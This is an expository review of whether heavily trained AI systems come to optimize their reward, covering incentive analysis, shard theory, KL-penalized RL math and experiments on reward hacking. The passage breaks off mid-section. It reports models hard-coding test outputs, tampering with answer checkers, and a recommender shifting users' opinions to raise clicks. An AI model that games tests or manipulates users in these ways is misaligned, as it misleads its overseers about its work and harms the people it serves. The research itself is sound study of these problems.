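# Do more capable, more heavily trained AI systems behave more like optimizers of their training signal?

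## Incentive analysis and its assumption of optimal behaviour

Incentive analysis is a method of predicting what an AI system will do from the objective it is trained on. The analyst works out which behaviour would score best on that objective and predicts that the trained system will behave that way. AI safety researchers use the method to find harmful tendencies, such as manipulation, before anyone builds or releases a system. For example, if a news feed would get the most clicks by making its readers angrier, an analyst can work that out from the objective and the setting alone. Critics object that training does not generally produce the best-scoring behaviour. Defenders answer that it comes closer to doing so as systems grow more capable and go through more training. The dispute matters in practice because one proposed way to prevent manipulation is to change the objective so that manipulation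 no longer improves the score.

### Reinforcement learning and the optimal policy

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a number that rates the result, and training then makes highly rated behaviour more likely. A program learning chess, for example, might receive 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. This training produces a policy, which is a mapping from situations to actions. The mapping can involve chance, so the program may play different moves in the same position. A language model is itself a policy that maps the text so far to what it writes next.

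The training signal is the reward or score that reinforcement learning uses to update the policy. A grader is whatever assigns that score. It can be a test suite that runs the model's code, a human rater, or a reward model, which is a second neural network that developers train to imitate human ratings. The score may not match what the developers want. For example, a program that passes every test in a test suite gets full marks even if it doesn't work anywhere else.

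An optimal policy is one with the highest expected reward available under a given objective and environment, where expected reward is the average over chance events, weighted by their probability. Changing the reward or the environment can change which policies are optimal, and several policies can be optimal at once. Because the definition does not refer to a learning algorithm, a network or a length of training, an analyst can derive an optimal policy for a system that does not exist yet, but it may be a policy that no real training run would ever reach.

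### Causal influence diagrams

The most developed form of incentive analysis represents the setting as a graph called an influence diagram. Influence diagrams were originally developed to help people make hard decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses them to predict the behaviour of machine-learning systems.

A causal influence diagram contains decision nodes for the system's choices, utility nodes for what the objective measures, and structure nodes for the rest of the setting. Arrows run from cause to effect and never form a loop. An arrow into a decision node marks information that the system has when it chooses. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that recommends a calorie intake. The recommendation is the decision and the user's fitness is the utility. The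 best intake depends on how active the user is, but the program observes only a step count from a fitness tracker, so the arrow into the decision comes from the step count.

The graph shows only which variables affect which. To calculate anything, the analyst must also give every node except the decision a function that determines its value from its causes and from chance. A policy plays that role for the decision node. Given a policy, every variable has a probability distribution, and the analyst can rank policies by the expected sum of the utility nodes. The 2021 results cover only diagrams with a single decision, but choosing a whole policy for a task with many steps can count as one decision.

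### The instrumental control incentive

A system may benefit from changes it cannot bring about. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program that would benefit if its opponent resigned immediately, but may have no move that makes this happen. Earlier definitions counted this as an incentive, but the instrumental control incentive requires both that a variable affects the score and that the system's decision can influence that variable.

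The formal definition rests on a thought experiment that Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe in plain words in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, part of an online sequence on causal foundations for safe AI. In the thought experiment, the decision comes in two copies. One affects the world only through some variable X, and the other has all the remaining effects. The first copy then takes some alternative value d, while the second keeps the decision the policy actually made. If expected utility changes, the influence on X was contributing to the score.

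In symbols, let U be total utility, c what the system observes, and X_d the value that X would take under decision d. Let U(X_d) be the utility that results when X takes the value X_d and everything else follows from the policy's own decision. An instrumental control incentive on X exists in context c if, for every optimal policy, some alternative decision d gives

E[U(X_d) | c] ≠ E[U | c].

An incentive on X exists only if every optimal policy gains through X. If two policies tie for the best score and one of them gains nothing through X, there is no incentive on X, since a system could do as well as possible without using that route. The definition ignores policies that fall short of the optimum, so a suboptimal system that earns most of its reward through X has no bearing on whether the incentive exists.

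Side effects also fall outside the definition. Every optimal policy for a video feed might leave viewers short of sleep, but if sleep doesn't affect the score, there is no instrumental control incentive on sleep. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024), a doctoral thesis whose third chapter expands the 2021 paper, introduces the broader term "impact incentive" for influence that comes with optimal behaviour, whether or not it improves the score.

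An analyst can often check for incentives by looking at the graph's arrows instead of doing the calculation. Everitt and colleagues prove in their 2021 paper that a graph admits an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to a utility node. "Admits" means that some choice of functions for the nodes would produce the incentive. The proof constructs an extreme choice, in which each variable on the chain copies the one before it, and under milder functions the same graph may carry no incentive. The absence of a chain is more conclusive, because then no choice of functions can produce the incentive.

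### A recommender that changes its users

Everitt and colleagues apply the definition to a system that picks posts for a user and whose objective counts clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, and they also change the user's opinions, which affect later clicks. The graph therefore has a path from the decision through the user's opinions to the utility node, so it admits an instrumental control incentive on opinion. For example, they suggest that posts that stir up strong emotion could raise the click rate if emotional users click more predictably. Carey and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the same worry, that such a system alters its users to make their clicks easier to predict.

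An invented example shows how the incentive arises. A recommender chooses once whether to show a user neutral or polarizing posts for two rounds. Neutral posts earn 0.50 clicks per round, whatever the user's opinions. Polarizing posts earn 0.40 clicks in the first round, but they shift the user's opinions so that the same posts earn 0.70 in the second.

| Posts shown | Clicks, round one | Clicks, round two | Total clicks | Total score from a fixed model of the original user |
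|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Polarizing | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1.10 | 0.80 |

With clicks as the objective, the optimal policy shows polarizing posts and gets 1.10 clicks. To test for an instrumental control incentive on opinion, we keep the polarizing posts but give the user the opinions that neutral posts would have left in place. The posts then get 0.40 clicks in each of the two rounds, or 0.80 in total. Because this total differs from 1.10 and no other policy is optimal, the incentive exists. The shift in opinion accounts for 0.30 of the 1.10 clicks.

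The incentive depends on the click rates as well as on the graph's arrows. If users with shifted opinions clicked at a rate of 0.55, polarizing posts would total 0.95 and neutral posts, at 1.00, would be optimal. The graph would be unchanged, but the incentive would vanish because opinion does not affect the clicks that neutral posts earn. At a rate of 0.60, the two policies would tie at 1.00, and there would still be no incentive because one of the two optimal policies does not use opinion.

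Everitt and colleagues propose a redesign that changes only the recommender's reward. A separately trained model of the user's preferences predicts how many clicks each post would get, and the recommender is rewarded for predicted clicks instead of real ones. Changes in the user's opinions no longer affect the reward, so the chain through opinion is gone. A chain through predicted clicks remains, so the system would still deliver posts that the user likes. In the invented example, a fixed model of the original user gives polarizing posts a score of 0.40 in both rounds. Their total is now 0.80, against 1.00 for neutral posts, so the optimal choice changes from polarizing to neutral posts.

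All this assumes that the model predicts the original user's clicks, which an imperfect model may not do. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it on posts that users see individually, so that it does not learn the effect of earlier posts. In Carey's version, the score is the clicks that a user would give after seeing posts that leave preferences unchanged. Developers cannot observe these clicks directly, so they have to infer them using assumptions about how opinions drift.

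Even with a perfect model, the redesigned system may still influence opinion. *Counterfactual control incentives*, a discussion on the AI Alignment Forum, attributes the remaining risk to the arrow that still runs from the posts to the user's opinions in the diagram. Suppose the invented recommender had another kind of post that the original user clicks on at a rate of 0.55 and that also happens to harden opinions. The redesigned score would favour that post, and opinions would move even though moving them added nothing to the score. Carey accepts the general point that the method works only if the variable is robust to unintended influence, and he considers it an open question when that condition holds.

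### From the optimal policy to the trained one

The theorem about chains of arrows has two halves, which apply differently to real systems. The half that rules incentives out does not assume optimal behaviour. Its proof starts with an arbitrary policy and shows that, without a chain through X, no decision can change the score by way of X, so it covers badly trained policies as well as perfect ones. Whatever policy results from training on the redesigned score, none of that score comes from changed opinions.

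The half of the analysis that finds incentives assumes optimal behaviour throughout. Given the diagram's arrows and numbers, the analyst can prove that every optimal policy for the click objective earns part of its score through the user's opinions. To conclude that a particular trained recommender will do the same, the analyst must also assume that training yields a policy close enough to optimal in this respect. Critics in the tradition of shard theory, who hold that training builds up habits tied to particular contexts, reject this assumption.

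A system can score close to the optimum without behaving as the optimal policy would. Suppose training on clicks leaves the invented recommender with a policy that shows polarizing posts to a fraction p of users and neutral posts to everyone else. It earns 1.00 + 0.10p clicks per user. At p = 0 the policy shifts nobody's opinions and still reaches about 91 per cent of the best possible score. A developer who knew only that the system performed within a tenth of the optimum could not tell whether it manipulated all of its users or none.

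The same arithmetic supports a more modest use of incentive analysis. Increasing p always raises the score under the click objective and always lowers it under the redesigned objective, where the policy earns 1.00 − 0.20p. These effects depend only on the objective, so they hold for bad policies as well as good ones. They show which direction a process that favours higher scores would push p, but not whether the process would move p that way or how far.

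The researchers who built the framework have described the link between optimal behaviour and trained systems with varying caution. Carey and colleagues are the most explicit, writing in 2020 that incentive analysis predicts behaviour imperfectly and assumes an agent "smart enough" to do what helps it attain its goals. Their conclusion repeats that the analysis depends on the agent being sufficiently capable of attaining utility, but not on how it works inside. This anticipates the defenders' answer by using capability to link the optimal policy to the real one, but it does not specify how much capability is enough. A recommender that never tried polarizing posts two rounds in a row would not discover the extra clicks in the second round, however well it predicted the first.

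Everitt and colleagues make bolder claims in places in their 2021 paper. They write that an agent trained on the redesigned score would regard changes in opinion as irrelevant to its performance. This is a claim about how a trained agent evaluates its options, but the theorem establishes only that the score does not depend on those changes. They list, among other limitations, that the graph does not measure how strong an incentive is and that the analyst must know the causal relationships in advance. They do not list suboptimal policies as a limitation.

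In the journal-length version, Carey suggests that the concepts fit AI systems more naturally than people, to the extent that developers train those systems on objectives they can write as a formula. This contrast is fair for the objective itself, since an analyst can inspect a reward function but not a person's utility function. But a written objective describes what training rewards, and it is still in dispute whether the resulting policy pursues that objective.

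Carey's chapter also defines a notion of intent that does not require the policy to be optimal. It compares a policy with a lower-scoring alternative and tests whether the advantage would disappear if the better policy lost its influence on some variable. In the invented example, the polarizing policy beats the neutral one by 1.10 to 1.00. If the user instead held the opinions that neutral posts would have left, the polarizing policy would score 0.80, so its advantage depends on the shift in opinion. Carey introduces the idea with optimal policies in mind, but the formal condition requires only that one policy outscore the other, so an analyst could also apply it to a mediocre recommender. The test would characterize a policy that already exists, but it does not help predict which policy a training run will produce.

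The post on incentives in the forum sequence describes the opposite error, in which the single-agent diagram shows no incentive but the behaviour looks as if there were one. In an actor-critic system, an actor chooses actions and a critic learns to score them. The actor's objective is the critic's score, which in the diagram does not depend on the state of the world that the action brings about, so the single-agent test finds no incentive for the actor to control that state. The actor still behaves as if it were trying to control it, because the critic keeps adjusting its scores to match the real reward, which depends on the state. A recommender could plausibly behave the same way if its developers kept retraining the click model on users whose opinions the posts had already changed.

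Everitt and colleagues discuss suboptimal behaviour in general only in a footnote to that post. They write that incentives capture some of the forces that shape an agent's behaviour, and they list computational constraints, the choice of learning algorithm and the environment interface as others. Greater capability might loosen the computational constraints, but it would not by itself remove the influence of the learning algorithm, which determines how the grader's reward changes the policy.

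## The objection from accumulated heuristics

Critics of incentive analysis start from this role of the learning algorithm. The best-known statement of their objection is *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner. He argues that reward strengthens whatever tendencies happened to lead to it, and that the resulting systems will mostly pursue things other than reward. On this heuristic-accumulation account, training reinforces many context-dependent decision tendencies and does not install the objective as a goal.

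### What a policy-gradient update does

Turner's argument concerns policy-gradient algorithms, which developers widely use to train language models. In the simplest of them, REINFORCE, the policy takes an action, the grader scores it, and the algorithm changes the network's parameters by

Δθ = α · R · ∇θ log πθ(a | s).

Here θ is the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The situation is s, the action is a, the reward is R, and α sets the step size. The policy gave the action it took a probability of πθ(a | s). The gradient of the log of this probability, ∇θ log πθ(a | s), is the direction in which a small change in the parameters raises the probability most. The update multiplies this gradient by the reward, so a high reward produces a large step towards repeating the action in similar situations, and a reward of zero produces no step.

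The expected value of this update, over actions sampled from the policy, is α times the gradient of expected reward. Training therefore tends to change the policy in ways that increase expected reward, and defenders of incentive analysis rely on this property.

To apply the formula to the recommender from the earlier example, suppose it shows polarizing posts with probability p = 0.1, and a single parameter θ sets p through the logistic function p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Each polarizing post earns 1.10 clicks and raises θ by 1.10 × 0.9α, or 0.99α, while each neutral post earns 1.00 and lowers θ by 0.10α. Neutral posts come up nine times as often, so the average change in θ is 0.1 × 0.99α − 0.9 × 0.10α = 0.009α, a small step towards the policy that earns more clicks.

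If the policy happens to sample no polarizing posts during a stretch of training, every update lowers θ, even though polarizing posts would have received more reward. Developers usually subtract a baseline from the reward, such as its recent average, so that an ordinary result causes no update. With a baseline of 1.00, a run of neutral posts would leave θ unchanged. Either way, the probability of an action that the policy never samples changes only as a side effect of updates on other actions.

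The reward R enters the formula only as a multiplier. The policy does not receive R as an input when it chooses an action, and the formula does not require the network to represent R, predict it or aim at it. The formula does not prevent this either, since a network that predicted its reward and acted on the prediction would get the same kind of update as any other.

The gradient is largest for the parameters that most affected the action's probability, so an update tends to strengthen the computation that produced the action. Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces such computations in policy-gradient training. In November 2022 he corrected this to a weaker claim, that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. The difference matters because several changes to a network can make the same action more likely, and the change that raises its probability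 fastest may not strengthen the reasoning that led to the action.

### Turner's argument

The starting premise is that reward changes a policy. Turner therefore thinks of a reward function as a schedule of reinforcement. He contrasts it with a utility function, which ranks outcomes by how good they are.

Turner imagines a trainer who presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. The robot's processing at that moment is presumably about trash and bins, so the updates strengthen tendencies such as grabbing trash that appears in the centre of its view. They strengthen a tendency to seek the button press only if that tendency has already influenced a rewarded action. If the robot always works in a blue room, blue walls also accompany reward, and Turner sees no more reason to expect the robot to think about reward early in training than to think about blue walls.

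The objection also depends on training leaving most actions untried. Some reinforcement learning algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy, but the proofs require thorough exploration. Turner points out that if a similar guarantee held for people, everyone would become addicted to drugs, however far away the drugs were, because the high reward would eventually draw them in. An agent that tried every action in the real world would soon destroy itself, so he concludes that the theorems don't apply to realistic training.

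Turner also answers the argument that training selects for high reward and must therefore produce systems that optimize reward. He replies that evolution selected for reproductive success, yet humans do not generally try to maximize it. Training that selects for reward also selects for whatever accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training selects equally for getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red objects.

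Turner's last premise concerns an agent intelligent enough to understand the button. Earlier training has already given it other aims, such as putting trash away. It can foresee that pressing the button would reinforce button-pressing and turn it into an agent that leaves trash lying around, so it avoids the button. In the comments, Jacob Cannell objected that an agent able to predict its own updates could also predict future reward and would pursue it. Turner replied that people noticed that vices reinforce themselves long before they knew about the brain's reward circuitry.

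This last premise is in some tension with the rest. An agent that protects its aims by foreseeing how training would change them is already planning coherently across situations, which is much of what defenders expect from capable systems. The premise therefore supports Turner's claim that reward won't be the aim, but gives little support to the claim that behaviour will remain a collection of habits.

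Turner predicts that trained agents will not "intrinsically and primarily" value reward, but he expects generally intelligent ones to value it weakly alongside other things. He clarified in 2023 that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, in which the agent learns a policy directly and does not plan with a separate model of its environment. He also allowed that training on a broad range of tasks might favour reward-directed thinking, since every task would reinforce it, while only one task would reinforce each task-specific habit. He had not yet analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a language model already trained on large amounts of text.

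### Shards

In an essay about people, Turner and Quintin Pope developed a positive account of what training builds. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes values as "shards", which are influences on decision-making that form through reinforcement and activate in particular contexts. When someone enjoys seeing a friend smile, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as the decision to visit. Over time this creates a shard that activates in situations involving friends.

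Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022) applies the idea to reinforcement learners in general. A child who reaches for a red disk in view and tastes a lollipop becomes more likely to reach for red disks. If the child happens to cry and this brings a lollipop within reach, reinforcement strengthens both the crying and the reaching, and the two join into a longer routine that responds to more situations. Shards can become quite sophisticated this way. Pope and Turner describe shards as bidding for plans. For example, a juice shard bids for plans that the learner expects to lead to juice, and a decision has to integrate the bids of several shards.

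Shard theory implies that a system's aims vary with which shards the context activates. A shard can involve planning, so the theory does not imply that trained systems are simple reflex machines. However, it has no settled mathematical definition of a shard, so nobody can yet derive from it how many shards a training run will produce or how they will combine. This makes the theory better at explaining why a policy might depart from the optimum than at predicting how it will depart.

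### Specification gaming, reward-seeking and reward optimization

Researchers often use "reward hacking" for several behaviours that have different implications for Turner's argument. A coding model whose code is checked by a weak test suite can illustrate them.

Specification gaming means getting a high score in an unintended way, whatever the motive. For example, a model games the specification if it writes a program that hard-codes the expected output for each listed test input instead of computing it. The model may do this purely out of habit, without any belief about who scores its work or how.

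A reward-seeking model chooses its behaviour based on what it believes the grader rewards. In a coding task, it would hard-code the test outputs if it believed only the tests counted, and write a general solution if it believed a careful reviewer would read the code. With a good grader, it behaves just as its developers want, so they may not notice that it is reward-seeking.

A reward optimizer, in Turner's stricter sense, reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. For example, it would submit an empty file that gets full marks rather than a working program that gets none. The definition depends only on choices, so a system can meet it without representing reward internally.

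Turner holds that people have observed almost purely specification gaming in language models, which his essay did not rule out. A model's written reasoning also doesn't settle whether it seeks reward for its own sake. If a model writes that it should do something to get more reward, it may mean only that it wants to do well, it may be repeating how AI systems talk in its training text, or it may want reward as a means to something else.

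Incentive analysis can predict how a policy behaves in training situations without identifying its motive, provided the policy scores high by the route the analyst found. A recommender that polarizes its users out of habit fits the analysis as well as one that does so by reasoning about clicks. The motive matters when the situation or the grader changes, because a habit and a belief about the grader can then lead to different actions.

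### Two consequences for incentive analysis

If Turner is right, a policy may never act on a correctly identified incentive, because it never tries the actions that would exploit it. It may also act on the incentive only in some contexts. Suppose the invented recommender's polarizing posts first increased clicks among people who comment on politics late at night. Training could then teach it to show polarizing posts only to those people, even though the posts would increase clicks among other users too.

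Removing an incentive may also leave the behaviour in place. Suppose the developers switch to the redesigned score after the recommender has learned to show polarizing posts with probability 0.9. These posts now score 0.80 against 1.00 for neutral ones, so the average update is −0.20 × 0.9 × 0.1α = −0.018α, and continued training gradually removes the habit. But if both kinds of post scored 1.00, the average update would be zero and the habit could persist indefinitely. A redesign can remove the advantage of manipulation without penalizing it. Even when it does penalize manipulation, training directly corrects the habit only in situations that come up during training.

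The habit can come from earlier training rather than from the objective. Before reinforcement learning begins, language models usually go through supervised fine-tuning, in which they learn to imitate example answers. *Countdown-Code* (2026) studies this stage with a task in which models can either solve a mathematical problem or tamper with the program that checks their answers. It found that open-weight models can learn such tampering from fine-tuning data when as little as 1 per cent of the examples contain it. An analyst who inspected only the later reward function would miss where this tendency came from.

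### Honest answers that taught hacking

The standard early demonstration that reward can fail to determine an agent's goal comes from a video game. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where a coin always lay at the right end. When they moved the coin after training, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. Running right and collecting the coin had earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward could not distinguish between the two goals. It could have done so if the coin had also moved during training, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when training covers more varied situations.

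In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) trained and tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on the same kind of task. Each task was a coding problem with several test cases, one of which was wrong. A correct program fails that test, so the model can pass every test only by adding a special case for the wrong one. The prompt began with an instruction to pass the tests even if this required special-casing, and the model did so in 28 per cent of its answers.

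The researchers then built a training set with no special-cased answers. They sampled ten answers per problem, used a language model to pick out honest ones, then searched the result by hand and found two or three hacks that the automatic check had missed. This left 146 examples. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these examples with the instruction still in the prompt, and another copy with the instruction removed.

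The copy trained with the instruction hacked less after training. The copy trained without it hacked significantly more than the original model, although every answer it learned from was honest. The researchers attribute the increase to the reasoning before each answer. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the reasoning passages, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32 per cent, and noted that one test was wrong in 20 per cent. In one passage, it considered adding a special case to satisfy the faulty tests, then implemented the correct logic. The researchers think training strengthened this attention to the tests along with the honest answers.

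They also trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. Hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started at high rates. But in every model, it was higher after training without the instruction than after training with it.

Turner, who suggested the idea behind the experiment, counts it as a success for the view that reward reinforces the computations behind an action. A commenter replied that training directly on written reasoning makes that reasoning more likely almost by construction. Turner's wider claim is about the unwritten computation inside the network, and an update could replace that computation with a different one that produces the same text. Another commenter observed that Azarbal and colleagues filtered out hacking answers only during training, so training and testing did differ.

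The policy-gradient formula further limits what the experiment shows. Fine-tuning on filtered answers resembles a policy-gradient step with a reward of 1 for honest answers and 0 for hacks, but only if the policy being updated produced those answers under the same prompt. The copy that kept its instruction roughly met this condition, and its hacking fell, as incentive analysis would predict. The copy that lost its instruction learned from answers produced under a different prompt. The experiment therefore shows that correct outcomes do not determine what a model learns, but not that ordinary reinforcement learning with an accurate grader increases hacking. The researchers write that their mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack.

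### The same answers with different instructions

An instruction can also make training on dishonest examples less harmful. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B, a small open-weight model, on coding answers that all hard-coded the result of a visible test. In some runs, they added an instruction to each training prompt asking for this behavior, such as a request for code that works only on the given test case. They then tested the model without the instruction.

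Models trained with the instruction hacked less and solved more problems correctly than models trained on the same answers without it. With two of the four instructions tested, the model ended up better than before training, even though every training example was a hack. Instructions unrelated to hacking worked much worse, so a difference between training and test prompts alone does not explain the result.

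Wichers and colleagues found similar effects in three other settings: a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, agreement with users' wrong answers in mathematics, and toxic replies to online posts. Instructions that brought out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training generally worked better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four cases. In a fifth, the coding task with Qwen, none of the instructions brought out any hacking before training, so this rule could not pick the best one. The method was also sensitive to wording; in the mathematics setting, replacing "Behave" with "Respond" in "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made the instruction far less effective.

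Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, tested whether such instructions limit emergent misalignment, the tendency of a model that learns one narrow bad behaviour to become harmful more broadly, for example by promoting anti-human views. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on three datasets that cause it: insecure code, reward hacking and, more surprisingly, unpopular tastes in art and music. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts substantially lowered the rate of broad misalignment in all three cases when the models were tested without that sentence. The models still learned the narrow behaviours, such as writing insecure code.

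Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the training answers less surprising to the model, which reduces the pressure to change its behaviour everywhere. The policy-gradient formula supports the same intuition. In the recommender example, the update after a polarizing post contains the factor 1 − p, so the change is small when the action is already likely. The explanation is incomplete, because telling these models at test time that they write insecure code still brought out broad misalignment, even though that sentence had not appeared in training.

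These results also affect how to interpret Azarbal and colleagues' report that training on honest answers without the instruction produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on answers that were all hacks. A commenter objected that the ordinary training had kept the instruction to special-case. Since asking for hacks during training can reduce what a model learns from them, the comparison probably makes the honest answers look more harmful than they were.

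In the inoculation experiments, copies of a model learned from identical answers but behaved differently afterwards. Knowing only which answers training favoured would not have been enough to predict the difference. This supports the heuristic-accumulation account and counts against simply inferring a model's policy from its training objective. But the experiments used supervised fine-tuning on fixed answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and receives scores on them, so continued training can correct tendencies that lose reward whenever they appear. The experiments do not test whether longer training would correct these tendencies enough to make the model behave like an optimizer of its training signal.

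### Turner's revision

By 2025 Turner had withdrawn one argument from his essay. He had reasoned that reward-seeking could become a system's main aim only if it took hold early in training, when the system would not yet know about reward. But language models learn the concept of reward from text before reinforcement learning starts, so a thought about reward can influence an early action. If the action scores well, training can strengthen the thought.

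He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, partly because models already know about reward. Models may also absorb the stereotype that clever AI systems always chase reward and apply it to themselves. He also thinks developers can shape a model's priorities more easily than he once believed, so getting one to prioritize reward might take little more than telling it to. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a reward optimizer, and he has published a test for that prediction. He stands by his claims that reward is not the target by definition and that realistic reward functions do not represent goals.

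The revision considerably weakens the objection for language models. The comparison with blue walls worked because an untrained robot has no more reason to think about reward than about the colour of the room. But a language model solving coding problems often does think about the tests, as the passages in the perfect-labels experiment show. The process that builds up other habits could then also build up a habit of working out what the grader rewards.

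### The counter-reply

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had made a version of the counter-reply in the discussion below Turner's essay. He argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so gradient descent will tend to favor seeking reward over time. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, objected that agents explore incompletely. Christiano replied that incomplete exploration would not plausibly produce a task-directed agent unless reward and task completion matched perfectly in practice. Byrnes answered that early experience might leave an agent wanting task completion, reward or both, since the two coincide at first. An agent that wanted task completion could then steer its exploration so that it never learned to seek reward instead. Richard Ngo agreed that agents may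 acquire goals other than reward before training converges.

Lukas Finnveden found Byrnes's answer less plausible when reward always differs slightly from task success. With human ratings, for example, a model can almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will score highly. If a grader's verdict differs from true task success in 2 cases out of 100, a policy that always completes the task earns 98 points, while one that always satisfies the grader earns 100. Turner's claim that selection favours both equally holds only when their scores are equal. Byrnes agreed that training favours the higher scorer, other things being equal, but noted that regularization, which pushes training towards simpler or smaller changes, could favour the lower scorer. The main question is whether small but persistent differences in reward eventually outweigh regularization and the policy's starting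 habits.

The counter-reply combines four premises that can fail separately:

1. More training and wider search bring a policy's behaviour closer to the reward optimum. This answers the claim that policies will miss rewarding actions because they never try them.
2. Selection for reward on varied tasks favours general pursuit of a goal over a long list of habits. Turner's own remark about broad task ranges points in this direction.
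3. Training, or the system's own reasoning, removes inconsistencies that are costly. Shards that work against each other waste effort and lose reward, so this premise implies that they will not remain in conflict.
4. The goal that results is the training signal or something that tracks it. Without this premise, a capable system could consistently pursue an aim that merely accompanied reward during training, as the coin-collecting agent did when it ran to the end of the level.

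Incentive analysis does not require all four premises for every prediction. If the first holds, an analyst can predict roughly what the recommender will do with the kinds of users and posts it was trained on. The other three matter for situations that training did not cover. If the second and third hold but the fourth fails, the system will pursue some goal consistently in those situations, but the analyst cannot derive that goal from the objective.

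## How reinforcement learning moves behaviour towards the optimum

The first premise of the counter-reply is that more training and wider search bring a policy's behaviour closer to the reward optimum. A language model already has many habits when reinforcement learning starts, so testing this premise requires knowing how much extra reward it takes to replace one. A short formula gives this amount when developers penalize the policy for departing from the starting model.

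### The optimum with a penalty for change

Developers often use such a penalty to keep a model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives to an output y, and π(y) the probability under the new policy. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the new policy's outputs. It is zero when the two are identical, and its unit is the nat. Training then aims to maximize

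J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where r(y) is the reward and β is the price of each nat in units of reward. A smaller β means more optimization pressure.

To find the best policy, combine the two terms into one average:

J(π) = β · E_π[log(π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / π(y))].

The expression π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) does not sum to 1 over all outputs, but dividing it by its sum, Z, gives a proper probability distribution:

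π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting this into the objective gives J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence in the second is zero only when π equals π*. The optimum is therefore π*, which gives each output a probability proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β).

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as updating a prior belief (the starting model) on evidence (the reward). *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole sequences of actions and their results. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the formula applies whether the reward reflects human preferences or an automatic check of correctness.

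When comparing two behaviours, Z cancels, and the odds of one against the other change by a factor of exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in reward. Suppose the invented recommender starts out showing polarizing posts 0.1 per cent of the time. These posts earn 0.10 more than neutral ones under the click objective and 0.20 less under the redesigned one. The optimal share of polarizing posts is then:

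| β | Click objective (gap +0.10) | Redesigned objective (gap −0.20) | Equal reward (gap 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.7% | 0.002% | 0.1% |
| 0.025 | 5% | 0.00003% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 96% | practically 0% | 0.1% |

Under the click objective, most of the change happens over a narrow range of β, and the share passes one half at about β = 0.0145. Going from 0.1 per cent to nearly always takes about 6.9 nats, the logarithm of 1,000. The penalty for that change is 0.35 in reward at β = 0.05 but only 0.07 at β = 0.01, and the recommender can gain at most 0.10. A behaviour that starts at one in a million would take 13.8 nats, twice as many. So even very rare behaviour can become dominant at the optimum under moderately higher pressure.

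With equal reward, the optimal policy keeps manipulating exactly as often as the starting model did, however small β is.

### From the formula to a training run

The formula describes the best policy under the penalty, but a training run may stop well short of it. One reason is that the policy-gradient update is small when a behaviour is rare. In the recommender example, its average size is α · p(1 − p) · gap. That came to 0.009α when polarizing posts were 10 per cent of the total, but at 0.1 per cent it is about 0.0001α, or 90 times smaller. A rare behaviour that would dominate at the optimum may therefore barely grow for a long time.

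The starting rate also does not reliably predict how soon a behaviour takes over. *SimHack* (2026) defines the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers hack. In its coding experiments, models with a higher initial rate of hacking did not always have an earlier onset. They would have if there were only two behaviours and a fixed gap. In a real run, each update also affects behaviour on other prompts, and *SimHack* models this spread to predict the onset.

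*Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) provides direct evidence that training runs can end without reaching better policies that were within reach. It constructs new policies from the updates of finished runs, without further training. On the DeepSeek and OLMo mathematics and coding runs it evaluated, these policies outperformed every measured checkpoint, or saved stage, of the original run.

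### Behaviour that training never samples

Policy-gradient training can reward only what the policy does. A language model gives some positive probability to every finite text that its generation rules permit, so it could in principle produce any of them. But *The Invisible Leash* (2025) distinguishes what a model could produce in principle from what it can be expected to produce in practice, which depends on how many samples the developers draw.

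If a behaviour has probability q in each of N independent episodes, the chance that it never occurs is (1 − q)^N, or roughly e^(−qN). A behaviour with a probability of one in a million has about a 90 per cent chance of never occurring in 100,000 episodes, but only about a 0.005 per cent chance of never occurring in ten million. The hundredfold increase in training therefore makes a behaviour that would probably never have occurred almost certain to occur at least once.

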